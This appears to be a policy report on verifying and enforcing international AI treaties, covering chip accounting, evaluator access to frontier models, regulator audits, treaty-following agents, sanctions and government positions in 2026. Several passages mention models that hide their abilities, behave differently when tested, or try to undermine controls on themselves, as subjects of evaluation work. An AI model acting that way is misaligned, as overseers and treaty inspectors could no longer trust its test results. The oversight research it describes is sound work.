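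Less intrusive methods are mostly not ready. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from data such as power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to evade it.

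A chip that securely counted its own operations would let inspectors check a training run without reading the code. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. That is a sensible standard for a treaty, because a state that knows it will probably be caught has a reason to comply.

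### Access to confidential models

Counting chips reveals little about what a model can do, so checking a capability limit requires testing the model itself. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before release.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, using the ordinary connection that programs use to send requests to a model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from these tests alone. A treaty body would need an upper bound to conclude that a model was below a threshold.

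Testing the final version also comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do harm while the developer's own staff are using it, often long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that the risk depends partly on how the company monitors its models, which a tester cannot learn from the model itself. The cause of the Hugging Face hacking incident arose much earlier in development, and Apollo thinks tests of the final version could not have caught it.

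Some developers had already begun to give outsiders more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the unedited reasoning that the models write before answering. In the autumn, companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

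Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information.

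The terms of an earlier review were much weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have stopped them from publishing, though it removed nothing from their review.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under the new terms, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

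On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Under a treaty, a disagreement like this could decide whether a developer had to stop. Other governments could not resolve the disagreement from a report with most of the best evidence removed, so a treaty body would need to see the full version in confidence.

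In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

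| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier review at Anthropic | One internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Limited to an agreed scope, for six people over four months | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays; Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
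| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment.

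These arrangements weaken the argument that developers cannot let outsiders see confidential work. But they are poor evidence that developers would accept a treaty's inspectors, because each company chose its evaluators and agreed the terms with them. Anthropic would probably object much more strongly to a team from a Chinese government institute than to evaluators it chose itself. A treaty would have to legally require developers to give access, set the minimum scope of that access, and prevent developers from choosing their own evaluators.

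### Accepting another country's results

The most likely tester is a government institute, since its staff can have security clearance and the government can order a company to cooperate. Other countries would have to decide whether to accept its results. If they did not, a developer might have to repeat the same tests in every country where it sold a model, and each new team of testers could leak information.

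In a working system for chemical safety, OECD members have had to accept each other's safety data since 1981 if the laboratory followed the agreed test methods and standards of laboratory practice. National authorities inspect the laboratories, and teams from other countries evaluate those authorities. More than 40 countries now take part.

A similar system for AI would need agreed tools, budgets and numbers of attempts, for the reasons in the section on capability, and tests that another institute could repeat. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Repeating an AI test is harder than repeating a chemical one, because developers could train their models on published questions. The institutes would have to share the tests privately and replace them often.

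Countries could also re-examine a sample of each other's decisions. Suppose an institute has approved 20 models, four of them wrongly. If foreign experts choose five at random and can recognise a wrong decision, they have about a 72% chance of finding at least one. This would deter an institute from routinely favouring its own country's companies, although a single dangerous mistake could easily fall outside the sample.

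The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's institutes at first. They could instead test a model together at a secure site in the developer's country, with neither side allowed to take data away. The main reason for either country to refuse may be that the other would learn something about its methods.

### Auditing products and regulators

For rules on uses, the evidence is usually in the records of the people who use the product. An auditor of the triage tool would need to check the records of patients who turned out to be urgent. In the earlier example, 1% of emergency patients need treatment within minutes, and the tool ranks 2% of these too low. An auditor who checked 100 emergency patients at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing such a mistake, compared with about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) if all 100 were urgent.

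Incident reports help, but they are hard to compare across countries. A country with no reported errors may have excellent AI triage tools, or its hospitals may not report errors. Foreign governments therefore need to know how that country's regulator works, which they can learn through an audit or a peer review.

ICAO, the aviation body, has audited national regulators since 1999. Its auditors ask the government hundreds of standard questions and look for evidence behind the answers. The questions cover eight elements of a working system:

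- a basic aviation law;
- detailed regulations;
- an authority with the necessary powers;
- qualified staff;
- technical guidance and tools;
- licensing and certification;
- continuing surveillance;
- the ability to resolve safety problems.

The score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. After the audit, the government must submit a plan to correct the weaknesses. If auditors find a serious danger that the government has not dealt with, ICAO can tell all its members about a "significant safety concern". It issued such a warning about Thailand in June 2015 and lifted it in October 2017, after Thailand had reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines.

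An auditor of medical AI could ask whether the regulator can demand a hospital's logs, how many of the regulator's inspectors understand the software, and what it did about the last ten reported errors. A regulator with satisfactory answers to 60 of 80 questions would score 75%, but that could still be a bad result if the other 20 included every question about inspections. A treaty should therefore set a minimum score for each element, such as inspections, as well as for the total.

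Even a high score does not prove that the regulator makes good decisions, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The FATF, the international body that combats money laundering, tries to address this by rating a country's laws separately from how well they work in practice. Its reviews also use experts from other member countries, who know the work but may hesitate to criticise a country that will soon review their own.

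Audits of this kind require much less of states than inspections of data centres do, because auditors can study a regulator's files without learning how to build a frontier model. But like the certification of states, they need agreed standards. When ICAO began its audits, it had more than 50 years of aviation rules to audit against.

### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building some treaty compliance into the AI itself. A treaty-following agent would carry out its user's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. The article focuses on agents that states deploy, for example in their armed forces, intelligence services or economic planning.

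Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on hospitals, and an army tells its AI agent to disable an enemy's communications network. Before acting, the agent would look for provisions that might apply. If it found that a hospital used the same network, it would consider how the ban applied, perhaps by consulting earlier rulings by the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the probability of a breach. If its estimate was 30% and the treaty allowed a risk of at most 5%, it would refuse and might suggest another target.

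States could reassure each other with fewer inspections by committing to use AI agents that refuse illegal instructions. This might appeal to governments that don't want foreign officials to see their agents' instructions. It would also make it harder for a government to benefit from an illegal attack and claim that its agent had acted alone.

AI systems are becoming better at the legal work needed to check compliance. In a 2025 international law competition for students, judges gave AI-written entries average to superior marks without knowing that AI had written them. They found the writing clear but the legal analysis weaker.

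The main objection is that other states would have to know that the agents follow the treaty and will keep following it. An agent's explanation of its reasoning is not enough evidence. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could correctly describe how to identify a rule of customary international law, but had not used that method to reach their own answers. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. A state could also pass an inspection with one agent and then replace it with another, or give the forbidden task to a department whose agents the treaty did not cover.

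Inspectors would therefore need continuing access to the systems that armies and intelligence services least want to show them. The article acknowledges that proving this to other states is an unsolved problem. Until somebody solves it, treaty-following agents could help a government that already wants to comply avoid accidental breaches, but would give its rivals little reason to inspect less.

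## Responding to breaches and getting states to join

When inspectors or auditors find a breach, the other parties' response should depend largely on why the state broke the rules. A government that cannot hire anyone to check medical software needs help, while one that hides a training run needs an incentive to stop. The parties also have to be careful with penalties, because a state that fears them can stay out of the treaty.

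### From publicity to the loss of chips

The mildest response is to publish the breach, which sometimes works well. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, others traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Nobody imposed a penalty. China denied large-scale illegal production, but it stepped up inspections and prosecuted some producers, and emissions soon fell. Publicity had several advantages here: anyone with the right instruments could confirm the finding, the culprits were companies and not the government, and China gave up little by stopping them. Publicity would have none of these advantages against a secret training run ordered by a government.

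Technical help suits states that want to comply but can't. Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted Russia's CFC exports, but donors also paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. For AI, help might mean providing foreign testers to a state whose own institute has too few.

The parties to a treaty can also suspend a state's rights. In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights because it had used chemical weapons. Syria still did not fully account for its stocks, and serious cooperation began only after its government fell in December 2024. Under the proposed International AI Organization, members would restrict trade with a state that lost its certificate, which could hurt that state more than losing a vote.

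Dispute settlement is most useful when two states disagree about what the treaty means, for example whether a model used only by its developer's staff counts as released. The International Court of Justice can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and cases usually take years. Its rulings are also hard to enforce against a powerful state. When the United States lost a case to Nicaragua in 1986, it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. An AI treaty could instead send disputes to a panel that must rule within a few months.

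Trade restrictions are harsher and affect many people who had nothing to do with the breach. Denying a state advanced chips is more targeted, but it works slowly if the state has a stockpile. A government can also exclude a developer from its market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the provider to withdraw a model. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and where the EU was affected, and that an open letter urged it to go as far as fines and market removal if necessary. Removal could also leave the hospital in the triage example without its tool.

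A treaty should sometimes let the parties try these responses out of order. If a regulator reports a medical error six weeks late, a letter is enough. But 10,000 undeclared chips could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days, so for a hidden training run the parties would need the power to restrict chips provisionally and argue the case afterwards.

### Trade rules and blacklists that may have worked

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with states that had not joined. From 1990 its parties could not import the listed chemicals, which included CFCs, from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. They later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A state could avoid these restrictions without joining if it showed that it followed the same limits as the parties.

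Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. South Korea had been expanding its own CFC production but joined in 1992, when its exports of refrigerators and air-conditioned cars were at stake. The economist Scott Barrett gives the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members much of the credit for its success. However, their effect is difficult to separate from that of money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. Cheap substitutes also appeared at about the same time.

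The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, since customs officers cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned. The International AI Organization's proposed ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI would have the same problem, because inspectors cannot tell from a tractor which AI model helped to design it.

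The FATF, which fights money laundering, relies on lists instead of import bans. Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in bank payment data, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sending no fewer.

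The lists seem to have changed laws more than practice. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had adequate rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that nearly all those assessed were still poor or mediocre at getting businesses to prevent money laundering. Under an AI treaty, a government might likewise pass a testing law to get off a list and then not fund the testers.

The lists also have little force against the most powerful states. The FATF has never listed the United States, although its assessors found in 2016 that American rules on disclosing who owns a company had serious gaps. Banks could hardly treat business with the United States as an unusual risk. A blacklist for AI might therefore work against a small country with lax rules on medical software but not against the two countries that lead in frontier models.

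### Whether trade measures over AI would be lawful

Nobody challenged the ozone treaty's trade restrictions at the WTO, so they are a weak legal precedent. WTO rules on goods generally forbid import and export bans and require a member to treat all other members alike. A ban on goods from a country without an AI certificate would break both rules unless an exception applied.

One exception covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. The same requirement applied when the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets, relying on a related exception for natural resources. It lost in 1998, partly because it insisted that other countries use essentially its own method of protecting turtles and had negotiated seriously with only some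 of the countries affected. It then began to accept other methods that worked about as well and offered talks to the remaining countries, and it won in 2001.

The hospital's country could probably defend a ban on imported scanners that contain an untested model, as long as the country accepted any test of similar quality, even from a country outside the treaty. A ban on tractors because an uncertified model helped design them would be much harder to defend, since the tractors endanger nobody. If the hospital used a tool over the internet, the WTO's agreement on services would apply. That agreement has similar exceptions, and its rules on market access cover only the sectors each member has agreed to open.

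WTO rules also include a security exception, which is the most likely defence for export controls on chips. It allows a member to protect its essential security interests during an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that members have wide discretion but that panels can check whether an emergency exists. In 2022 another panel rejected the security argument for American tariffs on steel, and the United States refused to accept the decision. China complained about American chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on them.

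States could avoid most of this uncertainty by getting a waiver from the WTO. In 2003 its members granted one for a scheme that bans trade in rough diamonds with non-participating countries, to stop rebels from using the diamonds to finance wars. A waiver formally needs the support of three quarters of the members, but in practice they decide by consensus, so China or the United States could block one for AI. A government that imposed restrictions without a waiver could delay any final ruling against it by appealing, because the WTO has no working appeals body.

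### When a state gains by breaking the rules

Suppose states A and B have agreed to limit frontier training. The payoffs below are illustrative and have no unit. Each pair lists A's payoff first, and higher is better.

| | B complies | B breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A breaks the rules** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

States A and B both do better if both comply than if neither does, because they avoid a dangerous race. But A gains 2 by breaking the rules whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if B complies, and 3 instead of 1 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so without checks both would break the rules and end up with 3 each instead of 6.

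Now suppose that the other party detects a breach with probability p, and that a state caught breaking the rules pays a penalty F and loses membership benefits worth b, such as access to chips. Breaking the rules no longer pays if

p × (F + b) > 2.

| Situation | p | F | b | Expected loss | Does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks | 20% | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Better detection | 50% | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | No |
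| Weak checks, large penalty | 20% | 12 | 0 | 2.4 | No |
| Weak checks, valuable membership | 20% | 5 | 6 | 2.2 | No |

Penalties and benefits are interchangeable in this calculation, but not when a state is deciding whether to join. If A stays out while B complies, A gets 8 and faces no penalty for a breach. If A joins and complies, it gets 6 plus the value of the benefits. So penalties for members give A no reason to join, but benefits worth more than 2 do. A penalty of more than 2 for staying out would also give A a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol used both, providing benefits through its fund and penalizing non-members through its trade rules.

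The model also assumes that B punishes A even if B is breaking the rules itself. If nobody enforces a treaty that both sides are violating, A is again better off breaking the rules when B does (3 instead of 1). Each state will then comply only if it expects the other to. This is a reason for the treaty to take effect only when both have ratified it, although that gives each a veto.

States that deal with each other for years also have reason to comply because a breach can bring retaliation. If A breaks the rules and B does the same from the next year on, A gets 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 over three years, compared with 18 if both had complied. Such retaliation has supported many arms control agreements. It might fail for frontier AI if one successful breach gave a state a lead so large that its rival could not retaliate. If such a lead raised A's payoff in the year of the breach from 8 to 20, A would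 gain 14 by breaching, and at 50% detection the penalty and lost benefits would have to exceed 28 to deter it. The size of the lead governments think they could win may therefore matter more than the wording of the treaty's penalties.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The United States and the EU were already far apart at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU warned against a race to the bottom. The UN's scientific panel told the meeting that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence for it is clear.

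On 21 September, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which called for stronger control of these models. It carried the names of the president of the European Commission and of leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Turkey. A day later, the version on the Dutch government's site listed 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

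The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call does not specify the thresholds or what the states should do once they meet, and it has no separate rules for medicine, transport or other uses.

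Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. Their absence did not always mean opposition. On 9 November, the United Kingdom, France and Japan signed a declaration in Paris with six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China and India did not sign.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is more detailed than the September call. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, including during training and internal use. The governments also recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when it crosses borders. But the declaration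 has no penalty for signatories that do none of this, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

In September, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). He presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). By the end of November, the plan was called the Manchester Compact. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) listed human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among its contents.

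Britain will put this agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Britain may find it easier to act as a broker because it has no national model to defend, but it is also asking other countries for standards that it has not imposed on its own companies. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

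The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether there should be global rules for AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Presidents Trump and Xi met that month, and they differed again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

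Xi's statement does not commit China to any particular test or inspection, and China would keep its Security Council veto if oversight ran through the UN. Despite Trump's objection to regulation, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and on 29 September he signed the industry's White House accord. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises this "morally binding" text for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

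The EU hopes the American position will soften. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with Congress, though she expected it to take time. The new majority could pass a testing law, but the president could veto it, and only the president can ratify a treaty.

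### Is a treaty without the United States and China useless?

When the September call came out, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) raised doubts about global rules that leave out the two leading AI powers. Some people go further and call a treaty without them useless. Whether that is true depends on several assumptions.

Most frontier models today come from the United States and China, so a treaty among other countries would do little about the models that worry people most in 2026. It could still prepare rules for those countries' own developers. France and Canada already have some, and as training becomes cheaper, more countries will be able to produce models with abilities that are dangerous now.

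Countries that join a treaty can influence developers outside it by setting conditions for access to their markets, if those markets are large enough. Suppose an American developer earns $40 billion a year, including $10 billion in member countries. If those countries require tests that cost $200 million, the developer will almost certainly pay for them to keep its sales there. But if they require it to cancel its next model, which it expects to bring in another $30 billion a year worldwide, it will probably leave their markets. Conditions on market access can therefore secure testing, documentation and incident reports much more easily than they can secure a limit on training.

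Developers sometimes stay out of a market because of its rules. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU a new model that could process images, because it found the rules unpredictable. Foreign governments may also retaliate. In 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Conditions of sale also do not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, or an attacker who downloads an open model elsewhere.

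The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies control essential steps in making chips, could in theory refuse to supply a state that rejected the treaty. But the Netherlands seems very unlikely to refuse the United States, on which it depends for its defence. Taiwan depends on American protection even more, and probably could not join the treaty because most states do not recognise it.

The claim also assumes that the treaty's only purpose is to restrain frontier training. If its purpose is to make triage tools safe, the absence of the two powers is not a serious problem. A hospital in Kenya would benefit from a common medical test even if American hospitals didn't use it, and foreign firms would have to pass it to sell to the hospital. Members could also warn each other about attacks and share the cost of testers. But the claim is close to the truth for a treaty meant to cap training compute,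 because members would restrict their own, mostly smaller, developers while the largest training runs continued elsewhere.

It also matters whether the missing states might join later. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after its first parties improved the terms. Russia, however, never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five European parties decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty that limits only its members' strength may lose them when they feel threatened by a state outside it. Members have much less reason to leave a treaty on medical tests.

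### Different duties, longer deadlines and aid

The terms that brought developing countries into the Montreal Protocol included later deadlines and financial help. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. They had until 2010 to end their use of CFCs, while richer countries had until 1996. The fund set up in 1990 paid the extra cost of switching to substitutes and has since provided more than $4 billion.

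An AI treaty could not simply copy the Montreal Protocol's division between developed and developing countries. The protocol treats China as a developing country, and an AI treaty that did the same would give longer deadlines to one of the two leading producers of frontier models. For rules based on capability, a state's duties should depend on whether it hosts frontier developers or large computing sites. Longer deadlines for developing countries make more sense for rules on uses such as medicine, because a regulator takes time to build and most of the risk falls on the country's own patients.

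The WTO's 2017 agreement on customs procedures lets each developing country sort its measures into three categories: those it will apply at once, those it will apply after a delay, and those for which it needs both a delay and outside help. Under a similar AI treaty, a country might report serious incidents from the start, begin checking triage tools after three years, and audit hospitals' use of them once donors had trained its inspectors. Governments could abuse this choice by claiming to need help with everything, so the treaty should list a few duties, such as incident reporting, that no country may postpone.

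Aid could be expensive. If 80 countries each needed $1.5 million a year for a small team of medical AI inspectors, the cost would be

80 × $1.5 million = $120 million a year,

which is more than the $90 million from the illustrative levy on developers in the section on institutions. Rich countries may still think it worth paying, since better regulators abroad would help their own companies to sell safe products there. The September call already asks governments to make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, though it does not name anyone who would pay.

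### A treaty that stops training only if the danger grows

Money is unlikely to persuade the United States or China to accept a limit on frontier training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a limit designed to be easier to accept. Its "conditional" treaty would let developers keep training above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise audits of each developer's models, information security and internal governance. The institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

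Governments can agree to this design without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a country would lose 100 units from a pause. A government that sees a 5% chance that the institutes will ever order one expects to lose 5 units (0.05 × 100), compared with 100 under an immediate prohibition. A government that thinks the danger is likely would get a binding promise that others will stop if it is proved right. The oversight is a burden in either case, but much of it resembles what the EU already requires of developers and what the leading companies have begun to accept voluntarily.

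For the condition to trigger a pause, the institutes would need to recognise the danger in time and agree about it. Recognising it is hard because a model can hide its abilities, and its failure on a test proves little. An American institute and a Chinese one might also read the same results differently, especially if one country would lose its lead in a pause. Requiring both to agree would let either prevent a pause, but if one could order it alone, its government might use a safety finding to hold back a rival.

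A pause would also come when it was hardest to enforce, because the models that triggered it would be the most valuable yet and a secret breach would bring the largest gain. The parties would therefore need working inspections, chip records and penalties before the institutes reached a finding. They would have to pay for most of a strict treaty's enforcement system while the limit was still only a possibility, and a government that expected never to need a pause might refuse.

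The institution in the September call would also act when models crossed a capability threshold, but only by bringing states together to talk. Under the conditional treaty, states would decide what happens next before anyone knows whose model will cross the threshold first.
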